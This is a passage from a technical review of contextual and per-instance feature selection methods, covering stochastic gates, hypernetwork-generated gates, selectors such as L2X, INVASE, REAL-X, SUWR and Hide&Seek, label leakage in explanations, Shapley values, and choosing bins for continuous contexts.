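| 0.5 | 16% | 16% | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.84λ |
| 0.3 | 27% | 8% | 0.37 | 0.3 | 0.73λ |
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50λ |
| −0.5 | 84% | 0.1% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16λ |

The noise also lets a gate with a low mean open in some training steps, so the model can return to a feature that has become useful. Because the penalty depends on whether gates are open, it does not shrink large coefficients as the lasso does.

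A gate value of 0.3 on a plot is easy to misread. It is the gate's value without noise. With the noise added in training, the gate is open with a probability of 0.73 and has an average value of 0.37. The original paper is therefore inexact when it calls the gates selection probabilities in the caption of its housing maps. So is *GRAFT* (2026), which uses fixed gates to predict survival times, when it describes the noise-free value as the gate's expected value.

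Sristi and colleagues prove that ideal on–off gates would be either always open or always closed in any given context. With everything else fixed, the expected loss changes linearly with the probability that a gate is open, so it is lowest when that probability is 0 or 1. The proof does not cover the clipped, noisy gates, which can settle between open and closed.

#### Gates that never quite close

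The hypernetwork ends with a sigmoid, which keeps every mean strictly between 0 and 1. This suits the start of training, when all gates should be near 0.5, but it prevents them from closing completely. Even with a mean close to 0, a gate is open in about half the training steps and lets through a fifth of its feature's value on average, and its penalty stays above λ/2. After training, every feature still has a gate slightly above 0, so the number of "selected" features depends on a cut-off.

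*Conditional Deep Canonical Time Warping* (2024) avoids this problem in a method for aligning two sequences in time. Its gates also depend on a conditioning input, but the network's output passes through tanh(v) + 0.5, which ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. A gate with a mean near −0.5 is almost always closed during training and exactly 0 afterwards (bottom row of the table). Contextual gates could use the same function without any other change.

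### Adding weights to the gates

A gate can turn a feature off but cannot reverse its effect. If a higher floor lowers an apartment's price in the city centre and raises it in the suburbs, a linear prediction model with gates can represent only one of these effects. In the weighted version, the hypernetwork therefore also outputs a weight wⱼ(z), which can be negative, and the prediction model receives wⱼ(z)sⱼxⱼ.

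If the prediction model is linear with coefficients θⱼ, the effect of feature j in context z is θⱼwⱼ(z)sⱼ(z). This is a varying-coefficient model with the same intercept in every context.

A simpler design would append the context to the features and train one network on both. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) studies how to control machines in changing conditions, including when a control starts to work in reverse. It proves that a hypernetwork can produce functions that a standard network with appended context cannot represent exactly. A simple example is the product z·x. A hypernetwork can output z as the weight of x, but a standard network with ReLU units is piecewise linear, so it can only approximate this curved surface. With enough units, the approximation can be as close as needed over a limited range. The hypernetwork's practical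 advantage is therefore that it may need less data or a smaller network.

### Accuracy on artificial data and images

The table shows the main results, with the reported variation across repeated runs after ±. The last row comes from the revised paper, where rerunning the unweighted gates gave almost the same results as before (86.9% for heart disease and 0.397 for housing).

| Method | Switching products, accuracy | Rotated digits, accuracy | Heart disease, accuracy | Housing, R² |
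|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, context as extra input | 50.1% | 83.9% | 83.7% ± 3.5 | 0.227 |
| Prediction model without selection, context as extra input | 71.9% | 98.2% | 83.9% ± 5.5 | 0.213 |
| Fixed gates, context as extra input | 51.5% | 98.3% | 87.9% ± 2.0 | 0.223 |
| Contextual explanation network | 50.1% | 87.7% | 84.2% ± 5.7 | 0.256 |
| Contextual lasso | 50.2% | 97.2% | 83.2% ± 5.3 | 0.462 |
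| Contextual gates | 100% | 98.7% | 87.6% ± 3.4 | 0.398 |
| Weighted contextual gates | 100% | 98.7% | 89.2% ± 1.7 | 0.531 |

The first column shows results for an artificial problem with 1,500 cases and 20 features, each either −1 or 1. The context has three values, and the outcome is x₁x₂ in the first, x₂x₃ in the second and x₃x₄ in the third. No feature is informative by itself, so the linear methods do no better than chance, and their 50% doesn't measure how well they use context. The ordinary network that received the context as an extra input is a better comparison, because it could have represented the rule. It averaged only 71.9%, while the contextual gates reached 100% in every run and opened for the right features in each context.

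The revised paper includes an artificial regression problem in which the relevant features also change with the context. The contextual lasso explained 73% of the variance in the outcome, the gates 87% and the weighted gates 99.6%.

For the image test, Sristi and colleagues rotated the digits in steps of 45 degrees. Contextual gates kept less than half as many pixels as fixed gates that weren't given the angle. But fixed gates that were given the angle kept 149 pixels, fewer than the contextual gates' 247, and were nearly as accurate, at 98.3%. So the reduction in pixels comes partly from knowing the angle. Contextual gates have better evidence from a test where the researchers varied the penalty so that each method kept between 10 and 50 pixels, in which they were more accurate than both kinds of fixed gates.

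A single contextual model was more accurate than eight separate models, one for each angle, when there were few training images, because it learned from all the angles together. It had 218,834 parameters, compared with 876,688 for the eight combined.

### Heart disease and house prices

For heart disease, with age and gender as the context, the weighted gates have the highest average accuracy, 89.2%. Their range of one standard spread either way, 87.5% to 90.9%, overlaps with the range for fixed gates with age and gender as extra inputs, 85.9% to 89.9%. These results therefore do not show that contextual gates predict heart disease better, but the contextual gates do use fewer features, 9.7 on average compared with 18 for the fixed gates.

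Sristi and colleagues prove that the best possible contextual gates are at least as accurate as the best fixed ones, since a hypernetwork can always output the same gates for everybody. The proof assumes ideal solutions and fixed gates that have no access to the context. Contextual gates can be less accurate than fixed ones when the models are trained on a limited number of patients, or when the fixed gates receive age and gender directly.

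For Beijing house prices, the context is latitude and longitude, and the prediction model is linear. The contextual lasso explained 46% of the variance and the unweighted gates 40%, but the gates used fewer features, 2.7 on average compared with 5.4. Sristi and colleagues attribute the lasso's advantage to its location-specific coefficients. The weighted gates, which add such coefficients, explained 53%, which supports this explanation.

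The gates for a building's age and renovation condition were more open in the centre, and so was the gate for whether the seller had owned the home for less than five years. The gates for elevators and subway access were more open in the outskirts. The elevator result agrees with the maps by Thompson and colleagues.

### One model in place of 7,866

The neuroscience experiment revisits a study by Levy and colleagues (2020) of mice that learned to reach for a food pellet after hearing a tone. The researchers recorded 342 neurons in the motor cortex to find out which ones distinguished successful attempts from failures, and when. They trained a separate classifier for each neuron in each of 23 time windows, for a total of 7,866 classifiers.

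Sristi and colleagues instead trained one model, with the activity of all the neurons in a time window as the features and the time as the context. As in the earlier study, the model could distinguish successful attempts from failed ones starting about two seconds after the tone. At that point, 17% of the gates were above 0.5. Of six example neurons in the paper, three became active in failed attempts and three in successful ones.

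Levy and colleagues had found that 12% of neurons showed prolonged activity after either success or failure. Fitting one joint model takes much less computation than fitting separate classifiers, but the two percentages, though close, measure different things. A separate classifier tests whether one neuron is informative on its own, while a gate shows whether the joint model uses that neuron alongside the others. If two neurons carry the same information, both can be informative on their own while one of their gates stays closed.

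The agreement is also a check against a known result. Maria Lavzin and Hadas Benisty worked on both studies, so the team knew what result to expect from the gates. At the 2025 COSYNE neuroscience conference, Sristi and colleagues proposed using the method more broadly to find groups of neurons whose role depends on circumstances such as task difficulty.

### When the context predicts the outcome by itself

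Sristi and colleagues designed the gates for contexts that do not predict the outcome on their own. The rotated digits and the artificial products meet this condition, and so does the mouse experiment if every attempt covers the same time windows. The heart disease and house price examples do not meet it, because older people have more heart disease whatever their cholesterol, and apartments in central Beijing generally cost more whatever their condition.

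The prediction model does not take the context as an input. Any direct effect of age or location can therefore reach the prediction only through the gates and weights, where it looks like a change in a feature's importance.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the outcome equals z, which varies evenly between 0 and 1. The only feature, x, has nothing to do with the outcome and is always close to 10. The prediction model multiplies the gated feature by 0.1. If the hypernetwork sets the gate to z, the prediction is

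0.1 × z × 10 = z

The prediction is almost perfect, and a plot of the gate shows the importance of x rising steadily from 0 to 1. Yet the model uses x as a constant that the gate scales, and differences in x between people have almost no effect. Replacing a value of 9.9 with 10.1 changes the prediction by only 2%.

The noise in training makes this harder but does not prevent it. Predicting 0.5 for everybody gives a squared error of 0.083. With σ = 0.5, an intercept in the prediction model and a negligible penalty, the best use of the gate lowers the error during training to about 0.05. The gate is then nearly closed when z is below 0.5 and nearly open when z is above 0.5, so a reader would conclude that x matters only when z is above 0.5.

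Weights make the problem worse. The gate can stay open for everyone while the weight encodes z, and this encoding reduces the training error to about 0.009. Weighted gates can therefore be more accurate than unweighted ones simply because they transmit the context better.

Centring the feature (subtracting its average) partly fixes this. In the example, x − 10 is positive for some people and negative for others. If x is independent of z, these values average to zero in every context, so a linear prediction model cannot use them to infer z. A nonlinear model still can, for example when the feature is coded as −1 or 1. The gate turns these values into −s or s, and a network can take the absolute value to recover s exactly, then use s to work out the context.

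### Does location have another route to the housing prediction?

In the housing experiment, latitude and longitude go only into the hypernetwork. The paper's algorithm calculates each prediction from the gated features, with no separate term for location. This is consistent with the feature counts, since the ordinary lasso keeps eight features, and ten when the researchers add the context to its inputs. Some features, such as whether there is a subway nearby, carry information about location, but only incidentally.

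The model therefore has to represent each area's price level through its gates. If the features are not centred, an open gate on an always-positive feature, such as a building's age, shifts every prediction in the area up or down. The gates for age and renovation condition were more open in the centre. The researchers suggest that buyers there may care more about these features, but the gates may also be compensating for the missing location effect, which would produce much the same maps.

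With location as two extra inputs, the linear models without contextual gates explained only 21% to 23% of the variance, compared with 40% for the models with contextual gates. But a linear model can only make predicted prices rise or fall steadily across the map, while a hypernetwork can also make them peak in the middle. Part of the gates' advantage may therefore come from a better description of where apartments are expensive.

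In tests by Thompson and colleagues, a deep network that received location as an ordinary input was nearly as accurate as the contextual lasso. This shows how accurate a model can be when it uses location flexibly, but a deep network can also learn effects of other features that vary by place. A more useful comparison would be a model with a flexible location effect and the same feature coefficients everywhere. If it came close to the weighted gates' 53%, the maps would be poor evidence that the importance of features varies across the city.

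### The sign and size of a weight

The revised paper's housing maps show each feature's weight multiplied by its gate, and the researchers read these values as positive or negative effects on price. But the prediction model then multiplies each feature by its own coefficient θ, which the maps omit. The table shows two versions of a model for one feature with the gate fully open.

| | Weight × gate in the centre | Weight × gate in the suburbs | θ | Effect in the centre | Effect in the suburbs |
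|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.5 | −0.25 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Version B | −0.5 | 0.25 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

Both versions make the same predictions, but their maps have opposite colours. Doubling every weight and halving θ would also leave the predictions unchanged. The data cannot determine which version training produces.

The signs on the housing maps are justified if every θ is positive, or if the researchers multiply the maps by θ before reading them. Fixing θ at 1 for every feature would also justify the signs, because the weights alone could then determine each feature's contribution.

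Some conclusions hold even if θ is unknown. Because θ is the same throughout the city, a feature has opposite effects where its map is positive and where it is negative. If its map value is twice as large in one district as in another, its effect is also twice as large. Each feature has its own θ, so comparing two features requires both their θ values and their units.

With a nonlinear prediction model, even the pattern across contexts may be arbitrary. Suppose the model multiplies its first two weighted inputs, as it could for the artificial products. Weights of 1 and 1 then give the same prediction as weights of 2 and 0.5. The hypernetwork can output a different such pair for every age, so the weight of x₁ can rise with age while the weight of x₂ falls, without changing any prediction. If the model squares its weighted input, a weight can even switch sign between contexts without changing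 the prediction.

An analyst can avoid this ambiguity by looking at predictions instead of weights. For a linear model, the full coefficient θⱼwⱼ(z)sⱼ(z) is how much the prediction changes when feature j rises by one unit. For a nonlinear model, the analyst can hold the context fixed, vary the feature and plot the prediction. Models that make the same predictions produce the same plot, however they split the computation between their networks.

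### Repairs and later designs

The contextual lasso suggests a repair for direct effects, because its intercept varies with location. A model with contextual gates could have a similar term:

prediction = g(z) + f(s(z)·x)

where g is a small network that reads only the context and f is the existing prediction model. In the example with x close to 10, g(z) = z would predict the outcome perfectly, and the penalty would then push the gate on x towards zero. Centring the features would help to keep direct effects out of the gates in a linear model. Neither step guarantees a clean separation when f is nonlinear, but the penalty on open gates at least makes g the cheaper route.

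Giving the context to f as an extra input would be riskier, because the network could then learn how the effect of cholesterol changes with age while the gate for cholesterol stayed open at every age. Predictions might improve, but the gates would no longer show how the model uses context.

Sristi and colleagues planned to let the context determine the parameters of the prediction model itself, including nonlinear ones. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) does something similar, using the set of features already known about a case as the context. A hypernetwork generates the prediction model's parameters from that set, so a patient with two test results gets a different model from a patient with five. According to the paper, if the best parameters change abruptly between similar sets, the hypernetwork can only produce a compromise between them. Contextual gates could have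 the same problem with a rule that changes at a particular age, since a smooth network tends to spread the change over neighbouring ages. Generating all the parameters also makes the model harder to explain, because thousands of changing parameters are much harder to plot than one gate per feature.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* cites the work on stochastic gates but describes a method in which each case's own linear model makes the final prediction. No later network can reverse or rescale the coefficients, so their signs show how each feature enters the calculation. But the coefficients can change with the features, so raising a feature with a positive coefficient may not raise the prediction.

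## Selecting features for each individual

Contextual gates can only show differences between contexts that an analyst thought to include. An analyst who doesn't suspect that alcohol changes the role of the ALDH2 genotype won't give the hypernetwork people's weekly alcohol intake, so the gates won't reveal the difference. Some researchers avoid this problem by explaining every prediction separately. A program examines one person's whole record and reports which features mattered for that person. Analysts can then look for patterns across people, and might notice that the genotype appears mainly in drinkers' reports.

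### Learned selectors

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced a method of this kind called L2X. They wanted to explain an existing model, so the outcome Y in their method is that model's output. For each case, L2X looks for the k features that provide the most information about Y. Checking every possible set would take too long, since there are more than two million ways to choose 5 features out of 50. L2X therefore trains two networks together:

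1. The selector reads all the features of a case and gives each one a weight.
2. The program draws up to k features at random, favouring those with high weights, and sets the others to zero.
3. The predictor receives the result and predicts Y.
4. Training adjusts both networks to make the predictions more accurate.

After training, the explanation consists of the k features with the highest weights. Producing it takes one pass through the selector, whereas LIME and the usual sampling methods for Shapley values run the original model thousands of times per case.

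L2X selects the same number of features for everybody, even if two are enough for one person and another needs five. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) removed this restriction. Its selector decides on each feature separately and is penalized for each one it selects. A third network, the baseline, predicts from all the features, and training compares the predictor's results with the baseline's to evaluate the selector's choices.

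This design resembles contextual gates, except that the selector takes the whole record as input. It can therefore compute the prediction itself and encode it in its choice of features, whereas the gates of a hypernetwork that takes only age as input can carry information only about age.

### How a selection can give away the answer

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) illustrates the problem with two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The outcome is their sum, so predicting it exactly should require knowing both. The selector in the table never reveals more than one feature.

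| x₁ | x₂ | What the predictor receives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x₁ = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x₂ = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Each entry in the third column occurs with only one outcome, so a predictor trained alongside this selector is always right. Given only that x₁ is 1, outcomes 1 and 2 should be equally likely. But the predictor can rule out outcome 1 because the selector reveals x₁ only when both features are 1. In the last row, a reader would conclude that neither feature mattered, although both did.

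Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found this kind of leakage in practice. They trained L2X to classify handwritten digits from a single pixel per image. Its accuracy was 96.0%, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image. One pixel's value cannot contain that much information about a digit. The selector had identified the digit and encoded it in the position of the pixel it selected. This is possible because a choice among 784 positions can carry up to 9.6 bits, and distinguishing ten digits takes only about 3.3.

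The training objective rewards selections that encode the predicted class. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the features fully determine the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature per case. When the outcome is uncertain, the selection can encode probabilities instead.

Their second result is that a selector can leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, a high level of troponin in the blood indicates heart injury. Heart imaging may then best predict the patient's risk of death, while a chest X-ray may be more useful if troponin is normal. A selector can pick heart imaging for the first group and the X-ray for the second. This choice reveals the patient's group to the predictor, so selecting troponin as well would add a penalty without improving the prediction. Troponin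 then never appears in an explanation, although it determines which features matter for every patient.

Joint training rewards the selector for leaving out the variable that defines the context. This undermines the main argument for individual explanations, which is that they reveal contexts nobody named in advance.

The researchers tested this on an artificial problem with 11 features. The outcome depends on x₁ and x₂ when the switch x₁₁ is negative, and on x₃ to x₆ otherwise. The switch is therefore relevant to every case, but INVASE selected it in only 41% of cases and L2X in 24%. According to the theory, an ideal selector would never choose it. The researchers explain that INVASE sometimes did because its training had not reached the best solution, and L2X did because it selects a fixed number of features and had room for it.

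### Training the predictor on random masks

Jethani and colleagues' method, REAL-X, trains the predictor separately from the selector. During the predictor's training, a random mask keeps or hides each feature with equal probability, regardless of the case. These masks contain no information about the outcome, so the predictor can learn only from the values that remain visible. The selector then learns to choose a small set of features that helps this predictor.

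The same idea can be used to test other methods. EVAL-X is a separate predictor, also trained on random masks, that predicts from the features another method has selected. If it is much less accurate than the method's own predictor, the selections probably contain a code. The table shows the results for handwritten digits. It includes BASE-X, a version of REAL-X that trains both networks together, to show how much of the difference comes from separate training.

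| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |

The exact figure for L2X means little because EVAL-X was not trained on images that show only one pixel. A random mask keeps about 392 of the 784 pixels and practically never fewer than 300. REAL-X's predictor has the same weakness when the selector chooses very few features. Comparing REAL-X with BASE-X is more informative because they differ only in how they train the predictor.

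In the problem with 11 features, REAL-X selected the switch in every case, but 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. The researchers also asked two radiologists to rank the four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected parts of the image were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and BASE-X came second with 2.29. The ranking shows that REAL-X selects medically sensible areas, but the radiologists could not judge whether the choice of areas also revealed the diagnosis.

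### Leakage that random masks do not prevent

Oosterhuis and colleagues define leakage more strictly. Under their definition, a selector leaks unless the probability of choosing a set of features depends only on the values of those features. If changing a hidden value could change the selection, the selection reveals something about that value. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* also defines the problem through conditional dependence, where the selection adds predictive information beyond the selected values.

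REAL-X does not meet this condition, because its selector uses the whole record. This can produce misleading explanations even when the predictor has learned no code. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two binary features and averages 1. A predictor trained on random masks then predicts 1 when both features are hidden. The selector can therefore hide both features whenever exactly one of them is 1, and reveal both otherwise. Every prediction is correct with an average of one feature revealed per case, although an exact prediction without leakage always requires both. For half of the cases, the explanation would wrongly suggest that neither feature matters.

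To check whether this happens in trained networks, Oosterhuis and colleagues used a problem with ten features, each 0 or 1:

y = (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈ + x₉x₁₀)²

There are only 1,024 possible cases, so they could closely approximate the best accuracy that any selector without leakage can achieve with a given average number of features. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X exceeded this limit. TabNet, a single network that selects features and makes predictions, also exceeded it, predicting y perfectly from two features.

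EVAL-X can miss this subtler leakage too. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a deliberately uninformative method of explaining a text classifier, which picks words by how strongly they are associated with the predicted label, without examining how the classifier reached its prediction. On film reviews, EVAL-X predicted the label from ten such words with 83.7% accuracy, which was too high for it to flag the explanations as encoded. Words that typically accompany a label help EVAL-X predict that label, whether or not the classifier used them.

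### Choosing features one at a time

The solution that Oosterhuis and colleagues propose is to prevent the selector from seeing a feature before selecting it. Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), works like a doctor who orders tests one after another:

1. The selector chooses a first feature without knowing anything about the case.
2. It sees the value of that feature and decides whether to stop.
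3. If it continues, it chooses another feature based only on the values it has seen.
4. It repeats these steps until it stops or reaches a limit. It can never remove a feature from the selection.

The selector never had access to hidden values, so the final selection cannot depend on them. On the problem with ten features, SUWR came close to the best possible accuracy without exceeding it.

The researchers also used the problem in which x₁₁ is the switch, with separate training and test data. SUWR selected the switch in every case and found 98% of the relevant features. Its AUC was 0.810, compared with 0.748 for REAL-X and 0.818 for a predictor given exactly the right features. INVASE reached 0.792 but selected the switch in only 56% of cases. The researchers think leakage makes the other methods overfit, since a code that works on the training data may fail on new cases.

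SUWR also learned to select the switch first. This is good evidence that contexts can emerge from individual explanations, because the method had no information about which of the 11 features was the context. But the switch in this problem is abrupt and applies to everyone, and there were 10,000 training cases.

To avoid leakage, the selector must make its first choice by the same rule for everybody. If it may choose only one feature, and all combinations of values are possible, the choice cannot depend on the individual, so the explanation is no more individual than a global ranking.

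The order of selection also affects which features appear in an explanation. Suppose the outcome is x₁x₂, both features are 0 or 1, and SUWR starts with x₁. For a person with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it stops there because the product must be 0, but for a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, it must also select x₂. The second explanation is longer even though both features play the same role in the product. A feature can therefore appear in many explanations just because the selector tends to select it early.

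Each step requires another run of the selector, so selection is slow when there are many features. For images, SUWR selected patches of nine pixels at a time. On pictures of clothing, SUWR was more accurate with six patches than a method that used the same ten patches for every picture. REAL-X was less accurate than that fixed selection.

*From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) also reveals an image in stages, until the classifier reaches a level of certainty the user has set. The method selects whole regions of similar pixels, because an evenly spaced mask can hide 80% of the pixels with little loss of accuracy and still explain nothing to the reader. But the selector receives the complete image from the start, so it does not meet the strict condition.

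### Replacing hidden features with random values

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) returns to training both networks together, but changes what the predictor receives in place of a hidden feature. L2X and INVASE set hidden features to zero, and the predictor can use the zero itself as a signal. In the paper's example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20 degrees, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. If the selector hides the temperature only on warm days, the predictor can learn that a temperature of exactly zero means "warm". The explanation then leaves out temperature on every warm day.

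Ellinson and colleagues prove that a selector can hide a switch in this way at least as often as the switch's most common state occurs, without making the predictions worse. If warm and cold days are equally common, the selector can hide the switch at least half the time. INVASE came close to this figure in their tests, selecting the switch in about 51% of cases and hiding it in the other 49%.

Hide&Seek avoids the recognisable zero by mixing each feature with a random value from the data:

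zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ

The first network, Hide, takes the case as input and outputs the share mⱼ, between 0 and 1. The replacement x̂ⱼ is drawn at random from the values of feature j. The second network, Seek, predicts from the mixed values. Because the shares vary smoothly, like contextual gates, the two networks can be trained together. The penalty on the shares starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so the networks learn to predict before they learn to leave features out.

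The table shows the results for the problem with the switch x₁₁. The first two columns are medians over 20 runs, and the last shows typical times for training on 10,000 cases and explaining another 10,000.

| Method | Relevant features found | Irrelevant among those selected | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 99% | 4% | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 98% | 15% | 1 minute 16 seconds |
| INVASE | 90% | 4% | 1 hour 19 minutes |
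| L2X | 44% | 65% | 3 seconds |

L2X had to select five features for every case, even those with only three relevant ones, which explains some of its errors. The comparison with REAL-X also depends on how the researchers set up the methods. On this problem, the share of irrelevant features that REAL-X selected was 11% in tests by Jethani and colleagues, 15% here and 42% in those by Oosterhuis and colleagues.

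#### Does Hide&Seek prevent leakage?

Ellinson and colleagues describe both REAL-X and Hide&Seek as free of leakage, meaning that the predictor cannot extract a code from the pattern of hidden features. The earlier finding about REAL-X uses a stricter definition, under which both methods can leak because their selectors take the whole record as input. The paper does not compare Hide&Seek with SUWR.

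Hide&Seek's theoretical guarantee assumes that Hide either keeps a feature or replaces it completely, and that replacements match the features that remain. In practice, the method mixes the original value with a replacement and ignores correlations when it draws that replacement. It counts a feature as unselected if the original value's share of the mix is 0.5 or less, but even a share of 0.4 lets through a usable signal. For a normally distributed feature, the mixed value still has a correlation of 0.55 with the original.

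The argument for the guarantee has a gap even under ideal conditions. According to the argument, the predictor's input has the same distribution as the original data, so the predictor cannot tell real values from replacements. This is true if the selected features are fixed in advance, but Hide selects them after seeing their values. Suppose a feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Hide keeps it only when it is 1. Half of the zeros then become ones at random, so the predictor receives a 1 in 75% of cases instead of 50%, and a 0 always means that the original value was 0. Random replacement therefore makes signalling much harder but does not rule it out.

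In the experiments, however, Hide&Seek selected the switch in more than 99.4% of cases on average, even when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9. A more complex method of drawing replacements, designed to account for correlations, did not improve the results.

Selecting the relevant features was harder with real data. The researchers generated artificial outcomes from the records of 30,000 credit card customers, with age as the switch. These records included closely related bills and payments from consecutive months. Hide&Seek found 87% to 96% of the relevant features, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. A bank that used these selections to justify its decisions would therefore often give the wrong reasons. In one problem without a switch, INVASE found every relevant feature and Hide&Seek found 67%. When the task was to predict actual defaults, the two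 methods had almost the same AUC (0.770 for Hide&Seek and 0.771 for INVASE).

### Shapley values for features the model did not use

Shapley values explain individual predictions without a selector that could send a code, but as Amoukou and Brunel object, they can credit features that the model did not use for a case. The simplest test function for R-LOCO shows how large this credit can be:

f = X₁ + X₂ when X₆ is at most 0, and f = X₃ + X₄ otherwise

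The features are again independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. In a case with X₆ below 0, x₁ = 0.3, x₃ = 1, and x₂ = x₄ = 0, the model predicts 0.3 and does not use x₃. The average prediction is 0.

The function is a sum of four terms, each containing one feature and the switch X₆. The Shapley value for a sum is the sum of the Shapley values for its terms, so we can compute them separately. The term for X₁ equals X₁ when X₆ is at most 0 and is otherwise 0. The term for X₃ equals X₃ when X₆ is above 0 and is otherwise 0. The table shows the expected value of each term, depending on what is known about the case.

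| What is known | Term for X₁ | Term for X₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The feature only (x₁ = 0.3 or x₃ = 1) | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| X₆ only | 0 | 0 |
| Both the feature and X₆ | 0.3 | 0 |

The entries in the second row are half the feature's value, because X₆ falls on each side of 0 half the time. With two players, the Shapley value is the average of what a feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when X₆ is already known:

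φ₁ = ½(0.15 − 0) + ½(0.3 − 0) = 0.225

φ₃ = ½(0.5 − 0) + ½(0 − 0) = 0.25

The unused feature receives more credit than the one that produced the prediction. In general, the score for x₁ is three quarters of its value and the score for x₃ is a quarter of its value, so x₃ has the larger absolute score whenever it is more than three times as far from zero as x₁, which happens in one case out of six.

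Amoukou and Brunel derive a general formula for models that apply a different linear rule in each of several rectangular regions. Under that formula, the score for a case can depend on the coefficients of rules that the model did not apply to that case. They argue that a sound local method should give no credit to a feature that neither influences the output nor is statistically related to a feature that does.

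But X₃ does influence the output for half of the comparison population for the Shapley value. Knowing only that x₃ is 1 raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.5. Learning that X₆ is negative cancels this increase, which contributes −0.25 to the score of X₆. X₆ also receives 0.075 for making x₁ affect the prediction, so its total is −0.175, and the three scores add up to the prediction of 0.3. Together, they correctly describe a case in which a high x₃ would have raised the prediction if X₆ had been positive.

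The credit also shrinks as the other side becomes rarer. If only 1% of cases had a positive X₆, x₃ would receive 0.005.

An analyst who wants to know only what the model used can change the comparison group. Among cases with X₆ at or below 0, the function is X₁ + X₂. The Shapley value is then 0 for x₃ and 0.3 for x₁. X₆, which defines the group, also receives 0. Choosing the group requires knowing where the model's rule changes, so for a trained model the analyst must find the regions first.

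The calculation casts doubt on the 0.41 that Shapley values scored on this function in the R-LOCO benchmark. Ranking X₁ to X₄ by the absolute size of their exact Shapley values would give a score of about 0.80. Credit for the unused pair therefore explains only part of the low score, and the rest must come from how the researchers estimated or ranked the values.

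## Grouping context values into bins

To see how a feature's importance depends on age or any other context, an analyst has to combine the individual explanations of people with similar contexts. For example, finding out which features a selector selects at a given age requires pooling its selections over all cases of that age. Sristi and colleagues see this step as the weak point of the individual approach. Few cases share exactly the same value of a continuous variable, so in their view the analyst has to resort to coarse bins, such as ages 40 to 50.

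They object that the cut points are arbitrary and that a separate model for each bin learns from only part of the data. Their comparison of one contextual model with eight separate ones on the rotated digits supports the second objection. But the digits have only eight angles, so the test does not measure how much worse the models get when a continuous context is split into coarse bins.

### What bins do to a gradual change

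A small example makes it possible to calculate that cost. Suppose the outcome is

y = cos(πz)·x + noise

The context z is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The feature x is independent of z, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The slope of x falls gradually from 1 at z = 0 to 0 at z = 0.5 and −1 at z = 1, so its average over the whole population is 0.

In a bin from a to b, the average slope is (sin πb − sin πa) / (π(b − a)). Two equal bins have average slopes of about 0.64 and −0.64, which show that the effect changes direction. Three equal bins have average slopes of about 0.83, 0 and −0.83. Anyone in the middle third would conclude that x is irrelevant to them, although the slopes there run from 0.5 to −0.5 and equal zero only at the centre.

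A score based on lost accuracy would avoid this mistake. For a model that follows the rule, shuffling x among the cases in the middle third raises the squared error by 0.17, compared with 1.41 in each outer third. But this score has no sign, so it would not show the change of direction.

Bins also exaggerate differences at their borders. Two people with z = 0.33 and z = 0.34 have slopes of 0.51 and 0.48, but a report with three bins gives them 0.83 and 0.

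### How many bins?

Three bins are nevertheless more accurate than two on average. Accuracy here means the squared difference between a person's true slope and the slope reported for that person's bin, averaged over everybody. This error has two parts. One is the variation of the true slope within each bin, which shrinks as the bins become narrower. For B equal bins, it is

½ × (1 − (sin u / u)²), with u = π/(2B)

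The other part is sampling noise. With n cases split into B bins, each bin contains n/B cases, so the estimated slope in a bin has a variance of about B/n. The table gives both parts for 200 cases.

| Bins | Variation within bins | Sampling noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.015 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.041 |
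| 6 | 0.011 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.101 |

Five or six bins are best, and 20 bins are almost as bad as two. The actual noise is slightly higher than in these figures, because a slope that varies within a bin also scatters the outcomes there.

The best number grows with the cube root of the sample. Within a narrow bin of width 1/B, the slope is nearly a straight line in z, and its variance is the square of its steepness divided by 12B². The average squared steepness of cos(πz) is π²/2, so the total error is approximately

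π²/(24B²) + B/n

Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives B³ = π²n/12. For 200 cases, B is 5.5. With eight times as many cases, B only doubles, to 11, and the error falls from 0.041 to 0.010. If the noise variance were 4 instead of 1, the best B for 200 cases would fall to about 3.5.

An analyst with real data does not know how steeply the slope changes, and so cannot calculate the number of bins directly from the formula. Analysts usually use cross-validation instead, trying several numbers of bins and keeping the one whose slopes best predict held-out cases.

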